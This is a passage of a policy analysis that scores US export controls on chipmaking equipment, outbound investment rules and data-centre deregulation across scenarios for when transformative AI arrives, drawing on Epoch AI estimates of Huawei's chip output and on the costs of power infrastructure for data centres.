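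Much of the direct cost would fall on allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the main targets. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and estimates of China's share of the company's revenue range from a fifth to nearly a third. The Dutch foreign ministry calls the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". ChinaTalk recalls that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American firms' European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington dropped the order within months. The comparison is imperfect because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years, and the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while chip tool sales matter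 mostly to a few companies.

Experts disagree about what a servicing ban would do. Some cited by ChinaTalk think advanced tools in China would stop working within a year. But ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers locally, and those engineers could keep repairing the same machines for a Chinese employer. Parts are harder to replace. DUV machines periodically need new lasers, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill doesn't make clear whether those companies could still supply them. China's RSLaser might supply some instead, and unauthorised vendors sell copies of many other parts. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, though they may be slower and too few. If ASML's machines stopped working, however, advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

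The MATCH Act would also prevent future presidents from lifting the controls on their own. Supporters count this as an advantage, since no president could trade the controls away in a negotiation with Beijing. In a regret analysis it is also a disadvantage, because a government that learns in 2032 that AI is coming late would want to loosen its controls and would need Congress to agree.

### When China could make enough chips

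Epoch AI's study uses Huawei as a proxy for China because the company makes about 80% of the country's domestic AI compute. It estimates Huawei's chip output from the memory the chips use, since a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on production. Its central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips.

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
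| Foreign HBM from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI then divides each chip's calculating speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each about a seventh as powerful, so its total output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

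Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect, and the stockpile should run out this year. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many AI chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, adds a tenth as much from the smaller company XMC, and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

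The gap between the companies is the product of two smaller gaps:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory shortage eases over these two years while its weakness in making powerful chips gets worse. Controls on HBM and its tools therefore constrain China most now, and controls on lithography will matter more by the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, even if Chinese memory factories grew faster than most analysts expect and made 18 times as much HBM in late 2030 as in late 2026.

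Other estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis's figure of 100,000 wafers measures factory capacity, which is a poor guide to how powerful the finished chips will be. When Epoch AI compares memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, Huawei's 2028 output rises from 1% of Nvidia's to 3.2%. Bandwidth may be the better measure for some ways of running AI models. Huawei's output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's if it obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it, which would cost over $40 billion. Rhodium Group estimates a much smaller gap for 2030, fivefold under strict controls if Chinese output grows fast, but it compares whole countries and so includes every Chinese chip designer.

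Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market overstates how close they are to Nvidia. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, so Chinese companies may have almost all the legal sales. But if Huawei makes 80% of China's AI compute, all Chinese designers together will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s this year, less than 5% of Nvidia's output. Chinese developers also still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed to finish even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

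All of this output still depends on foreign machines, so it would not make China self-sufficient even if it met demand. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019. The specialist in the online debate said that Shanghai's SMEE, set up over 20 years ago to make lithography machines, had yet to produce the more advanced kind of DUV machine and had almost no market share.

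Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking two layers of circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. It has begun with phone chips and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Stacking is much harder with large chips. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips are free of defects, then at the same defect density only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips are (0.7^(800/137) ≈ 0.12). Both layers of a stack must be good, so about half of the small stacks would work, but under 2% of the large ones.

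The evidence suggests China will become self-sufficient in the second half of the 2030s, with several years of uncertainty either way. Very capable AI could bring the date forward by helping Chinese engineers, even before it transforms the economy.

### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, Stanciuc reports. Dutch members of parliament have similarly warned Congress that Washington could undermine the advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Both have an interest in ASML's sales, but that doesn't mean they are wrong.

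Analysts at the Asia Society and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reply that China was already doing everything it could. Beijing set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A year later, its *Made in China 2025* plan aimed to meet 70% of the country's chip needs at home by 2025. CXMT was founded in 2016. On this view, the controls could hardly have created China's ambition to make its own chips, which predated the main American rules of 2022 by eight years.

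The subsidies show that China had the will and the money, but its toolmakers also needed customers. A chip factory loses a great deal when a machine performs badly, so Chinese factories preferred foreign tools while they could buy them, and domestic toolmakers had few chances to learn from their mistakes. The controls pushed Chinese factories toward domestic tools. Revenue at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, roughly tripled between 2021 and 2024. Reuters reported in late 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Some effort has also moved to technology that the controls don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding stacked chips, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

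The extra customers help most where Chinese companies were already close to making competitive tools. In etching and deposition, the controls have probably sped up the replacement of foreign tools. In lithography, two decades of support have not produced a competitive machine, and a few more years of guaranteed orders may not either. The argument that controls backfire therefore applies much more strongly to a ban on all tools than to a ban on EUV machines.

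Even if equipment controls make China self-sufficient sooner, they can leave it with less compute until then. Suppose China would become self-sufficient in 2036 with controls and in 2041 without them. Before 2036, the controls leave it with fewer chips, because without them it could have used foreign machines to make as many as it wanted. But the country that imposed the controls loses the leverage it would have had between 2036 and 2041, when it could have cut off a China that still depended on its machines. The controls help that country if transformative AI arrives before 2036, but may hurt it if the arrival is in 2039.

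Testing the claim properly requires knowing what Chinese companies would have done without the controls. One method is to compare tools that Washington restricted in 2022 with similar tools that it didn't, and check whether Chinese suppliers began to gain market share faster in the restricted group after that year. This works only if Chinese suppliers had been gaining share at the same rate in both groups beforehand and the controls had no effect on the unrestricted tools. Neither condition is safe to assume, because Washington chose the tools in which China was weakest, and Chinese chipmakers that fear further rules may stop buying unrestricted foreign tools too. The AI boom also raised demand for Chinese chips at around the same time.

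The closest econometric evidence is indirect. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field. They found that more separation was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and market value among Chinese firms. Patents are a poor measure of progress in China because local governments have long paid companies to file them. The lower productivity counts against the idea that separation makes Chinese firms stronger, at least within the years the study covers.

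The economist Réka Juhász studied a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars that cut some French regions off from British cotton yarn far more than others. The regions that lost most of their British imports expanded mechanised spinning faster, and the advantage lasted for decades. However, French makers could already build spinning machines. A ban on chips resembles the blockade because it removes foreign goods and leaves the market to local producers. A ban on lithography machines withholds the equipment those producers would need to respond. Chip controls are thus more likely than lithography controls to speed up Chinese industry, and each makes the other more effective for as long as China can't build the machines.

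### Retaliation

Beijing usually responds to controls by restricting materials that other countries need. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its limits on DUV machines, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that electronics makers use. In December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on HBM and chipmaking tools, and the next day China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

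Rare earths give China a stronger way to retaliate. Manufacturers use these metals in the magnets inside motors, missiles and hard drives, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and in May a magnet shortage stopped work at a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. That October China announced far wider restrictions, ten days after the United States had extended its export rules to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Three weeks later the United States agreed to suspend its extended rules for a year in exchange for China suspending the new restrictions.

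China has also discouraged purchases of American chips. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from using products from the American memory maker Micron, which warned that it could lose a low double-digit percentage of its revenue. Beijing later pressed companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, which hurts Nvidia and protects Huawei.

ChinaTalk suggests that controls passed by Congress might provoke less retaliation. The president's negotiators could tell Beijing that the law was out of their hands, as happened with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which limited trade with the Soviet Union. China might equally restrict rare earths anyway, since its leaders can retaliate against American industry whichever branch wrote the rule.

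China can retaliate against new equipment controls within days and do damage within weeks, while the controls take about five years to affect AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the United States suffers the full damage from retaliation and gets almost none of the benefit from the controls.

China's rare-earth restrictions, like US chip controls, lose some of their force over time because the targeted country develops other supplies. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in Australian mines and reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% in a little over a decade. In 2025 the US government bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. If transformative AI arrives late, the United States has more time to develop other supplies, but China also has more years in which to retaliate, so it's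 reasonable to give the cost of retaliation the same score in every scenario.

### War over Taiwan

Thompson argues that chip controls leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan. Equipment controls can strengthen the deterrent instead, because a China that can buy chips from TSMC but can't make its own depends on Taiwan for longer. This fits Thompson's preference for selling chips and withholding the machines that make them. If Washington also denies China the chips, China loses TSMC's AI chips with or without a war, and equipment controls can't restore the deterrent.

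Once China is self-sufficient, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would do much more harm to the United States than to China's AI industry, unless enough production had moved to places such as Arizona. Bringing self-sufficiency forward is therefore a drawback in the late scenarios.

The risk that equipment controls lead to a war over Taiwan is easy to exaggerate. China imported nearly $400 billion of chips in 2024, most of them unrelated to AI. Attacking Taiwan would put those imports at risk, along with China's export markets and shipping, and could lead to war with the United States. If such a war scores −10, a policy would have to raise its probability by ten percentage points to lose one point, which is a lot to expect from controls on chipmaking equipment. The Taiwan argument therefore widens the range of plausible scores if transformative AI arrives late, but doesn't shift the centres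 of those ranges.

### Scores for the three versions

A government can impose countrywide controls like those in the April version of the MATCH Act, including the servicing ban. It can keep today's targeted controls, which block EUV machines, some DUV machines, HBM and sales to listed companies and factories. Or it can have no equipment controls, which has a payoff of 0. The payoffs are for the United States, so ASML's losses count only through the strain they put on the alliance. The payoffs are also based on American rules on selling finished chips staying roughly as they are.

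| Effect of countrywide controls | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and weaker Chinese chips | +3 | +6 | +5 | +2 |
| Lost sales and strain with allies | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Retaliation | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Stronger Chinese toolmakers | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Total** | **0** | **+3** | **0** | **−4** |

| Effect of today's targeted controls | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
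|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and weaker Chinese chips | +2 | +3 | +4 | +2 |
| Lost sales and strain with allies | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Retaliation | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stronger Chinese toolmakers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+2** | **+2** | **−1** |

Reducing China's chip production gains little in the early scenario because Chinese factories supply only 10–20% of the compute that the country's companies use, according to figures from Fist and colleagues. Almost all of the early gain comes from HBM limits, which act faster than limits on machines, and from the chance that a servicing ban would stop some factories by 2029. Countrywide controls do best in the middle scenario because by then they would be reducing China's chip output, and China would probably still be unable to replace ASML's machines.

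If copying is easy, Chinese developers still need chips to run the models they copy, so both versions keep a gain of 2, but the costs outweigh it. After ten years of guaranteed orders, Chinese toolmakers would by then be selling abroad and competing with American ones.

| Version | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide | 0 (−3 to +4) | +3 (−2 to +7) | 0 (−4 to +5) | −4 (−6 to 0) |
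| Targeted | +1 (−1 to +3) | +2 (0 to +5) | +2 (−2 to +4) | −1 (−3 to +2) |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for late arrival depend most on when China can build its own lithography machines. They are weighted mostly toward arrival between 2036 and 2040, when those machines may still be scarce. If transformative AI arrived in 2050, the +4 for targeted controls where copying is hard would fall to about 0 and the total to −2. The same would be true of arrival in 2040 if the Shenzhen prototype led to large-scale production by 2032. The biggest uncertainty in the countrywide scores is the effect of a servicing ban. If Chinese engineers can keep ASML's machines running without ASML's help, countrywide controls would add little to today's controls except heavier retaliation and angrier allies, and their middle score would drop to about 0.

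## Estimating the payoff of investment restrictions

A Chinese chipmaker may need a decade or more to replace ASML's machines, but a Chinese AI company that loses an American investor can often find another investor within months. The case for investment restrictions therefore depends less on cutting off the money than on cutting off what comes with it, such as advice, contacts and reputation.

### Three sets of rules

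US outbound rules limit American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. The Treasury's 2025 programme bans some AI deals and only requires others to be reported, depending partly on what the system is for and partly on how much compute was used to train it. In general, Americans can't invest in a Chinese company whose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and must report the investment if the model took between 10²³ and 10²⁵. They may still buy shares on a stock exchange, because the Treasury thought such purchases were less likely to bring a company benefits beyond money.

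Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, and in October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules to carry it out. The rules would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, "AI system" would include robots, drones and self-driving cars, and the Treasury dropped its compute thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models. The ban would also cover much of biotechnology. The proposal exempts stock purchases and investments of $50,000 or less (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). Public comments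 closed on December 7, and the final rule is due by March 13, 2027.

Inbound screening covers foreign investment in American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases and can recommend that the president block them. In 2017 President Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. A 2018 law extended the reviews to some minority stakes, such as those that give the investor a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. The reviews slow investors from friendly countries, and in February 2026 the US Treasury Department (2026) asked for ideas on making them faster, including through a programme for investors it already knows.

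China restricts foreign investment too. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for more than $2 billion, but China's planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal (China Money Network, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*, 2026). The founders have since taken back control, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese company Tencent its largest shareholder.

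In July, Beijing strengthened its oversight of Chinese investment abroad (Cheng 2026, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*). Since September 15, the authorities can also stop citizens from leaving the country if they see a risk to industrial or technological security (IANS 2026, *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’*). Those affected include founders, engineers and specialists (Prior 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*).

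### What an American investor provides

The US Treasury Department says American investment often brings greater standing, help with management, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further funding. China can replace some of these benefits much faster than others. The replacement times in the table are judgements.

| What the investor provides | Possible replacement | Time needed |
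|---|---|---|
| Money | State funds, Chinese technology companies, Gulf investors, a stock market listing | Months |
| Management advice | Chinese venture firms, some of which began as branches of American ones | Little or none |
| A reputation that attracts other investors | Well-known Chinese investors, mainly within China | One to three years |
| Contacts with foreign customers and engineers | Few good replacements | Many years |

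Beijing has plenty of money for this purpose. The third phase of its chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times as much as the first. In 2025 it created a 60-billion-yuan AI fund and announced a venture fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. Foreign investors can also help. Saudi Aramco's venture fund joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2024. Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax each raised more than $500 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

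Evidence on the quality of state money is mixed. Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese private fund managers to rate profiles of possible investors, and found that the managers on average disliked investors with government ties. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared government and private venture funds and found that the government funds chose companies that looked weaker at the time but then grew faster. State investors may therefore be difficult to work with and still be a reasonable source of capital.

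Investors' advice does help companies. Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend studied American venture firms that had already invested in a company when a new airline route made it easier to visit. These companies then produced about 3% more patents, and their patents received about 6% more citations. Because the investors had chosen the companies before the route opened, the gain probably came from closer involvement rather than from picking better companies. But much of this expertise is already in China. The American firm Sequoia opened a Chinese branch in 2005 and announced in 2023 that the branch would split off. The branch now invests as HongShan, with the same leader and the experience of those 18 years.

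Foreign contacts are the hardest benefit to replace. A state fund can't introduce a founder to American customers, and having one as a shareholder may put those customers off. Manus moved to Singapore partly to escape these difficulties.

Investors also learn from the companies they fund, which is the main reason to screen Chinese investment in the United States. In *Fencing Off Silicon Valley* (2020), Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues examined foreign companies' investments in American start-ups from 1976 to 2015 and found signs that knowledge passed to the investors. In their model, foreign money also lets American entrepreneurs try projects they couldn't otherwise afford, but they show that a government may still be right to make such investments more expensive.

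Outbound investment gives American investors information about Chinese companies. A partner with a seat on a Chinese company's board sees its products, costs and hiring plans years before a competitor does. A ban on outbound investment also ends this access.

### What happened to the money

American venture investment in China fell by about 91% before the United States restricted it, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, according to Rhodium Group. President Biden announced the restrictions in August 2023, and they took effect 17 months later. Beijing's campaign against its own internet companies, which began in 2020, and new obstacles to listing Chinese companies in New York made it harder for investors to get their money back. By 2021 members of Congress had proposed screening outbound investment, so some investors may also have expected American restrictions. The policy could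 therefore account for part of the earlier fall, but nobody knows how much.

Chinese investment in the United States followed a similar path. It fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, according to Rhodium Group, and the law that expanded CFIUS passed only in August 2018. CFIUS had already become stricter by then, but Beijing had also begun to limit how much money its companies could take abroad.

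The amount of money that the outbound rules can still withhold is therefore small. As a rough estimate:

funding shortfall = American share of funding × share of American money that nobody replaces

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that deals with at least one American investor made up 37% of the money that Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2021. This overstates the American share because it includes money from the other investors in those deals. If restrictions removed all of this money and other investors replaced four-fifths of it, the companies' funding would fall by 0.37 × 0.2, or about 7%. If the American share has since fallen by nine-tenths, like venture investment as a whole, the drop would be under 1%.

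Data from the US outbound investment programme don't show what effect it has had. The US Treasury Department counted 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies from 2021 to 2023, or about 106 a year. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or 57 a year. The difference doesn't prove that investment fell by half, because investors report only the less sensitive deals, and the rest are exempt or illegal.

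A better test would compare American investors with European and Asian ones, before and after January 2025, in sectors the programme does and doesn't cover. Biotechnology would be a useful comparison, since the original programme left it out. The test would still be difficult because there are few deals, investors had 17 months to prepare, and Europeans often invest alongside Americans, so an American withdrawal can change how the Europeans invest.

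### What the rules cost

Complying with the existing programme costs little overall. The US Treasury Department put the direct cost at $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year, assuming 318 deals a year, three times the number in its data. Each deal takes lawyers and managers up to 100 hours: 10 to understand the rules, up to 40 for extra checks and 50 to file a notification. That comes to $13,000 to $29,000 per deal, which is small for an investment of $10 million but could take more than a quarter of one worth $50,000.

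One critic of the estimate thought the true impact was at least 10 times greater. Ten times the higher figure would still be only $92 million a year, which Nvidia earns in about two hours. The new rules will cost more because they cover more sectors and more kinds of deals. Rhodium Group notes that American executives at foreign companies would also, for the first time, have to report certain deals they direct.

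The larger cost is the profit that investors give up, which the Treasury did not try to estimate. Manus is a poor example of profits lost to American rules because Beijing cancelled its sale to Meta, though its valuation had risen from $500 million when Benchmark invested to $2 billion when Meta bought it. The existing American programme also exempts full buyouts that end Chinese ownership, since these move a company out of China's control.

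### If transformative AI arrives late

There is a strong case that outbound investment rules achieve little in the late scenarios. A Chinese company that lost an American investor in 2026 would have had eleven years to find others by 2037, and Beijing's new venture fund is meant to last until about 2045. Money also wasn't the main constraint, if Liang Wenfeng's remark about chips holds for other Chinese developers. Supporters of the rules have a better argument about contacts. If breakthroughs are hard to copy, a rival benefits from knowing which American engineers to hire and which approaches have failed. Investors can legally pass on this knowledge, which can stay useful for years.

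A broad ban could make the United States less informed about China for a long time. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. If transformative AI arrives late because companies are slow to adopt AI, some of the most valuable lessons about using it in factories may come from Chinese companies that make or use robots. The proposed ban would keep American investors out of Chinese robot makers. It would also end notifications about such deals, since they would be illegal. If Washington lifted the ban in 2036, American venture firms might need another decade or more to rebuild the knowledge that Sequoia's Chinese branch took with it when it split off.

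Investment restrictions do little direct harm to research ties, which also worry critics, because the Treasury never intended the programme to cover research between universities. Other security policies give an idea of what would happen if it did. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. They found that the quality of work by Chinese researchers with American co-authors fell relative to that of researchers with European co-authors. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China also became less productive once federal investigations began. A hawkish official might count the Chinese losses as a gain, but the American losses would count against the policy in any scenario.

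A narrow rule avoids most of these costs and is easy to change. The Treasury can alter the compute thresholds by regulation and exempt individual deals that serve the national interest. Since the COINS Act, ending the whole programme would take a vote in Congress, but the Treasury could still drop any additions, such as biotechnology, that go beyond the sectors Congress named.

Lifting the American rules wouldn't necessarily bring the investment back, because Beijing's restrictions would still apply. An American investor who can't count on selling a Chinese company to an American buyer, or on its founders being free to travel, has good reason to stay away even if Washington allows the investment. Beijing's restrictions therefore reduce both the benefits and the harms of the American rules. China's rules also hurt China. Holding on to Manus may have kept some good engineers within Beijing's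 reach, but the next ambitious founder can learn from the case and start a company abroad.

### Scores for the three versions

The *broad ban* is the Treasury's October proposal as it applies to AI and chips. The *narrow ban with notification* is the existing programme. The third version has no outbound rule. CFIUS screening and the controls on chips and equipment are the same in all three.

| Effect of a broad ban | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
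|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less help for Chinese companies | +2 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Lost profits and compliance costs | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lost knowledge and contacts | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **+1** | **−1** | **−2** |

A broad ban scores only +2 in the early scenario because chips limit Chinese AI companies much more than money does. It does best if American investors would otherwise have helped Chinese start-ups hire engineers and win foreign customers in the decisive years. In the late scenarios, Chinese companies have time to find other backers, while Americans lose profits and knowledge every year the ban is in force.

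| Version | Early | Middle | Late and hard to copy | Late and easy to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban | +2 (0 to +4) | +1 (−1 to +3) | −1 (−3 to +1) | −2 (−4 to 0) |
| Narrow ban with notification | +1 (0 to +2) | +1 (0 to +2) | 0 (−1 to +1) | 0 (−1 to +1) |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The narrow ban captures about half of the early gain because it covers the developers with the largest models. Its costs are too small to register on the scoring scale. Notifications may add some value in the late scenarios by showing the government where American money is going, but 57 notifications a year provide little information.

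The broad ban's scores depend heavily on what other countries do. The US Treasury Department accepts that foreign investors, including some from countries that aren't American allies, may replace American ones. If they do, the ban would achieve almost nothing while American investors bore the full cost, and its scores would fall towards the bottom of each range. If Europe, Japan and the Gulf states adopted similar rules, Chinese companies would have far fewer ways to replace foreign contacts, and the scores could rise by a point or so.

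## Estimating the payoff of deregulation and public support for AI building

Deregulatory industrial policy is meant to speed up the country that adopts it, whereas chip controls, equipment controls and investment restrictions are meant to slow a rival. If transformative AI arrives late, the adopting country's own taxpayers and electricity customers therefore bear most of the losses. Some of the policy's measures stay useful for much longer than others.

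### What Washington and the states have done

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It called for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, more federal land for them, and less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. The plan had no legal force of its own. Federal agencies, Congress and the states have since made separate decisions on its parts, with uneven results.

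| Part of the package | Position in December 2026 | What is left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and grid connection | Federal order covers federal reviews; grid operators have proposed new connection rules | Power plants and grid links with decades of use left |
| Public land and credit | Energy Department sites on offer; loans under way | Land the government can lease again, and perhaps bad loans |
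| Tax relief | Generous federal deductions; many states cutting back | Very little, because most of it pays for chips |
| Limits on AI safety rules | An executive order against state laws; bills in Congress | No physical assets, and possibly less public trust |

The 2025 order on permits speeds up federal reviews, but most data centres also need state and local permission, which has become harder to get. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* (2026) reports that at least 81 cities and counties have moratoria on data centres. New York recently became the first state to halt construction of large new ones, according to Thomson Reuters. Pennsylvania instead offers developers faster state permits if they bring new power supplies and pay all the costs they cause.

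The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees electricity transmission between states. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. The orders cover faster studies, limits on passing costs to other customers, and new services for users that can cut their consumption on request. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

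The largest grid operator, PJM, serves 13 states in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. It wanted to cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM's would study requests from power plants and large users in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Texas runs most of its own grid outside FERC's control, and its governor paused new data centre connections in the summer while the operator audited the proposals.

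The federal government has gone further in providing public land and credit. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for AI data centres. That November it lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

### What a gigawatt costs and how long it lasts

Economists measure data centres by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion. The costs below are his breakdown for a 200-megawatt campus multiplied by five, and the lifetimes are rough estimates.

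| Part of a 1 GW campus | Cost | Useful life | Left after ten idle years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $28 billion | About 5 years | Nothing |
| Building and cooling | $11 billion | 20–30 years | A shell that may need refitting |
| Power infrastructure | $2 billion | About 40 years | Three-quarters of its life |

A data centre may become obsolete before the building wears out. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that racks of ordinary servers used 5–10 kilowatts each, while current AI racks can draw well over 100, so many older data centres can't take them without extensive work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gives a higher cost estimate of $60–80 billion for a 1 GW campus, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. If most of the difference is in the chips, the short-lived part of the campus is even larger.

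A developer can wait to buy chips until customers appear, but the utility must commit earlier because a power plant and a grid link take years to plan and build. The power supply, the cheapest part of the campus, is therefore what a company is most likely to build too early, and other electricity customers may end up paying for it.

### If demand arrives ten years late

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a power plant and grid link for a campus due to open in 2028, and the campus needs no power until 2038. The utility recovers the cost in equal yearly payments over *n* = 40 years, with a return of *r* = 7%:

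yearly charge = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) = $2 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻⁴⁰) ≈ $150 million

If nobody else uses the plant, as in the table, ten idle years cost $1.5 billion, and the contract determines who pays. The second contract resembles one that Ohio regulators approved for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025, under which large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years.

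| Contract | Developer pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum charge | $0 | $1,500 million |
| Minimum charge of 85% for 12 years | $1,275 million | $225 million |
| The same, but the developer leaves after five years and pays an exit fee of three more years' charges | $1,020 million | $480 million |
| The same, but the developer goes bankrupt after two years and has posted no security | $255 million | $1,245 million |

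Without a minimum charge, a utility with a million customers would have to collect an average of $150 more a year from each. A minimum charge cuts that to about $22 if the developer stays in business, so it needs to be backed by a deposit or a parent company's guarantee. The contract also has to outlast the delay. Louisiana's regulators approved three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus and let the utility include their cost in its general rates, according to Data Center Observer, although the plants should run for decades and Meta's contract lasts 15 years.

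Developers and utilities rarely agree on such terms easily. Utility Dive reports that American Transmission Company, which owns much of Wisconsin's grid, negotiated charges for Microsoft's data centres with an affiliated utility, without involving Microsoft. Microsoft says it will pay for the infrastructure it needs, but objects that it could pay twice, that the exit fee would be a windfall, and that the agreement still doesn't stop costs from reaching households. Microsoft has an obvious interest in paying less. State regulators, who don't share that interest, called the agreements an improvement that needs more work.

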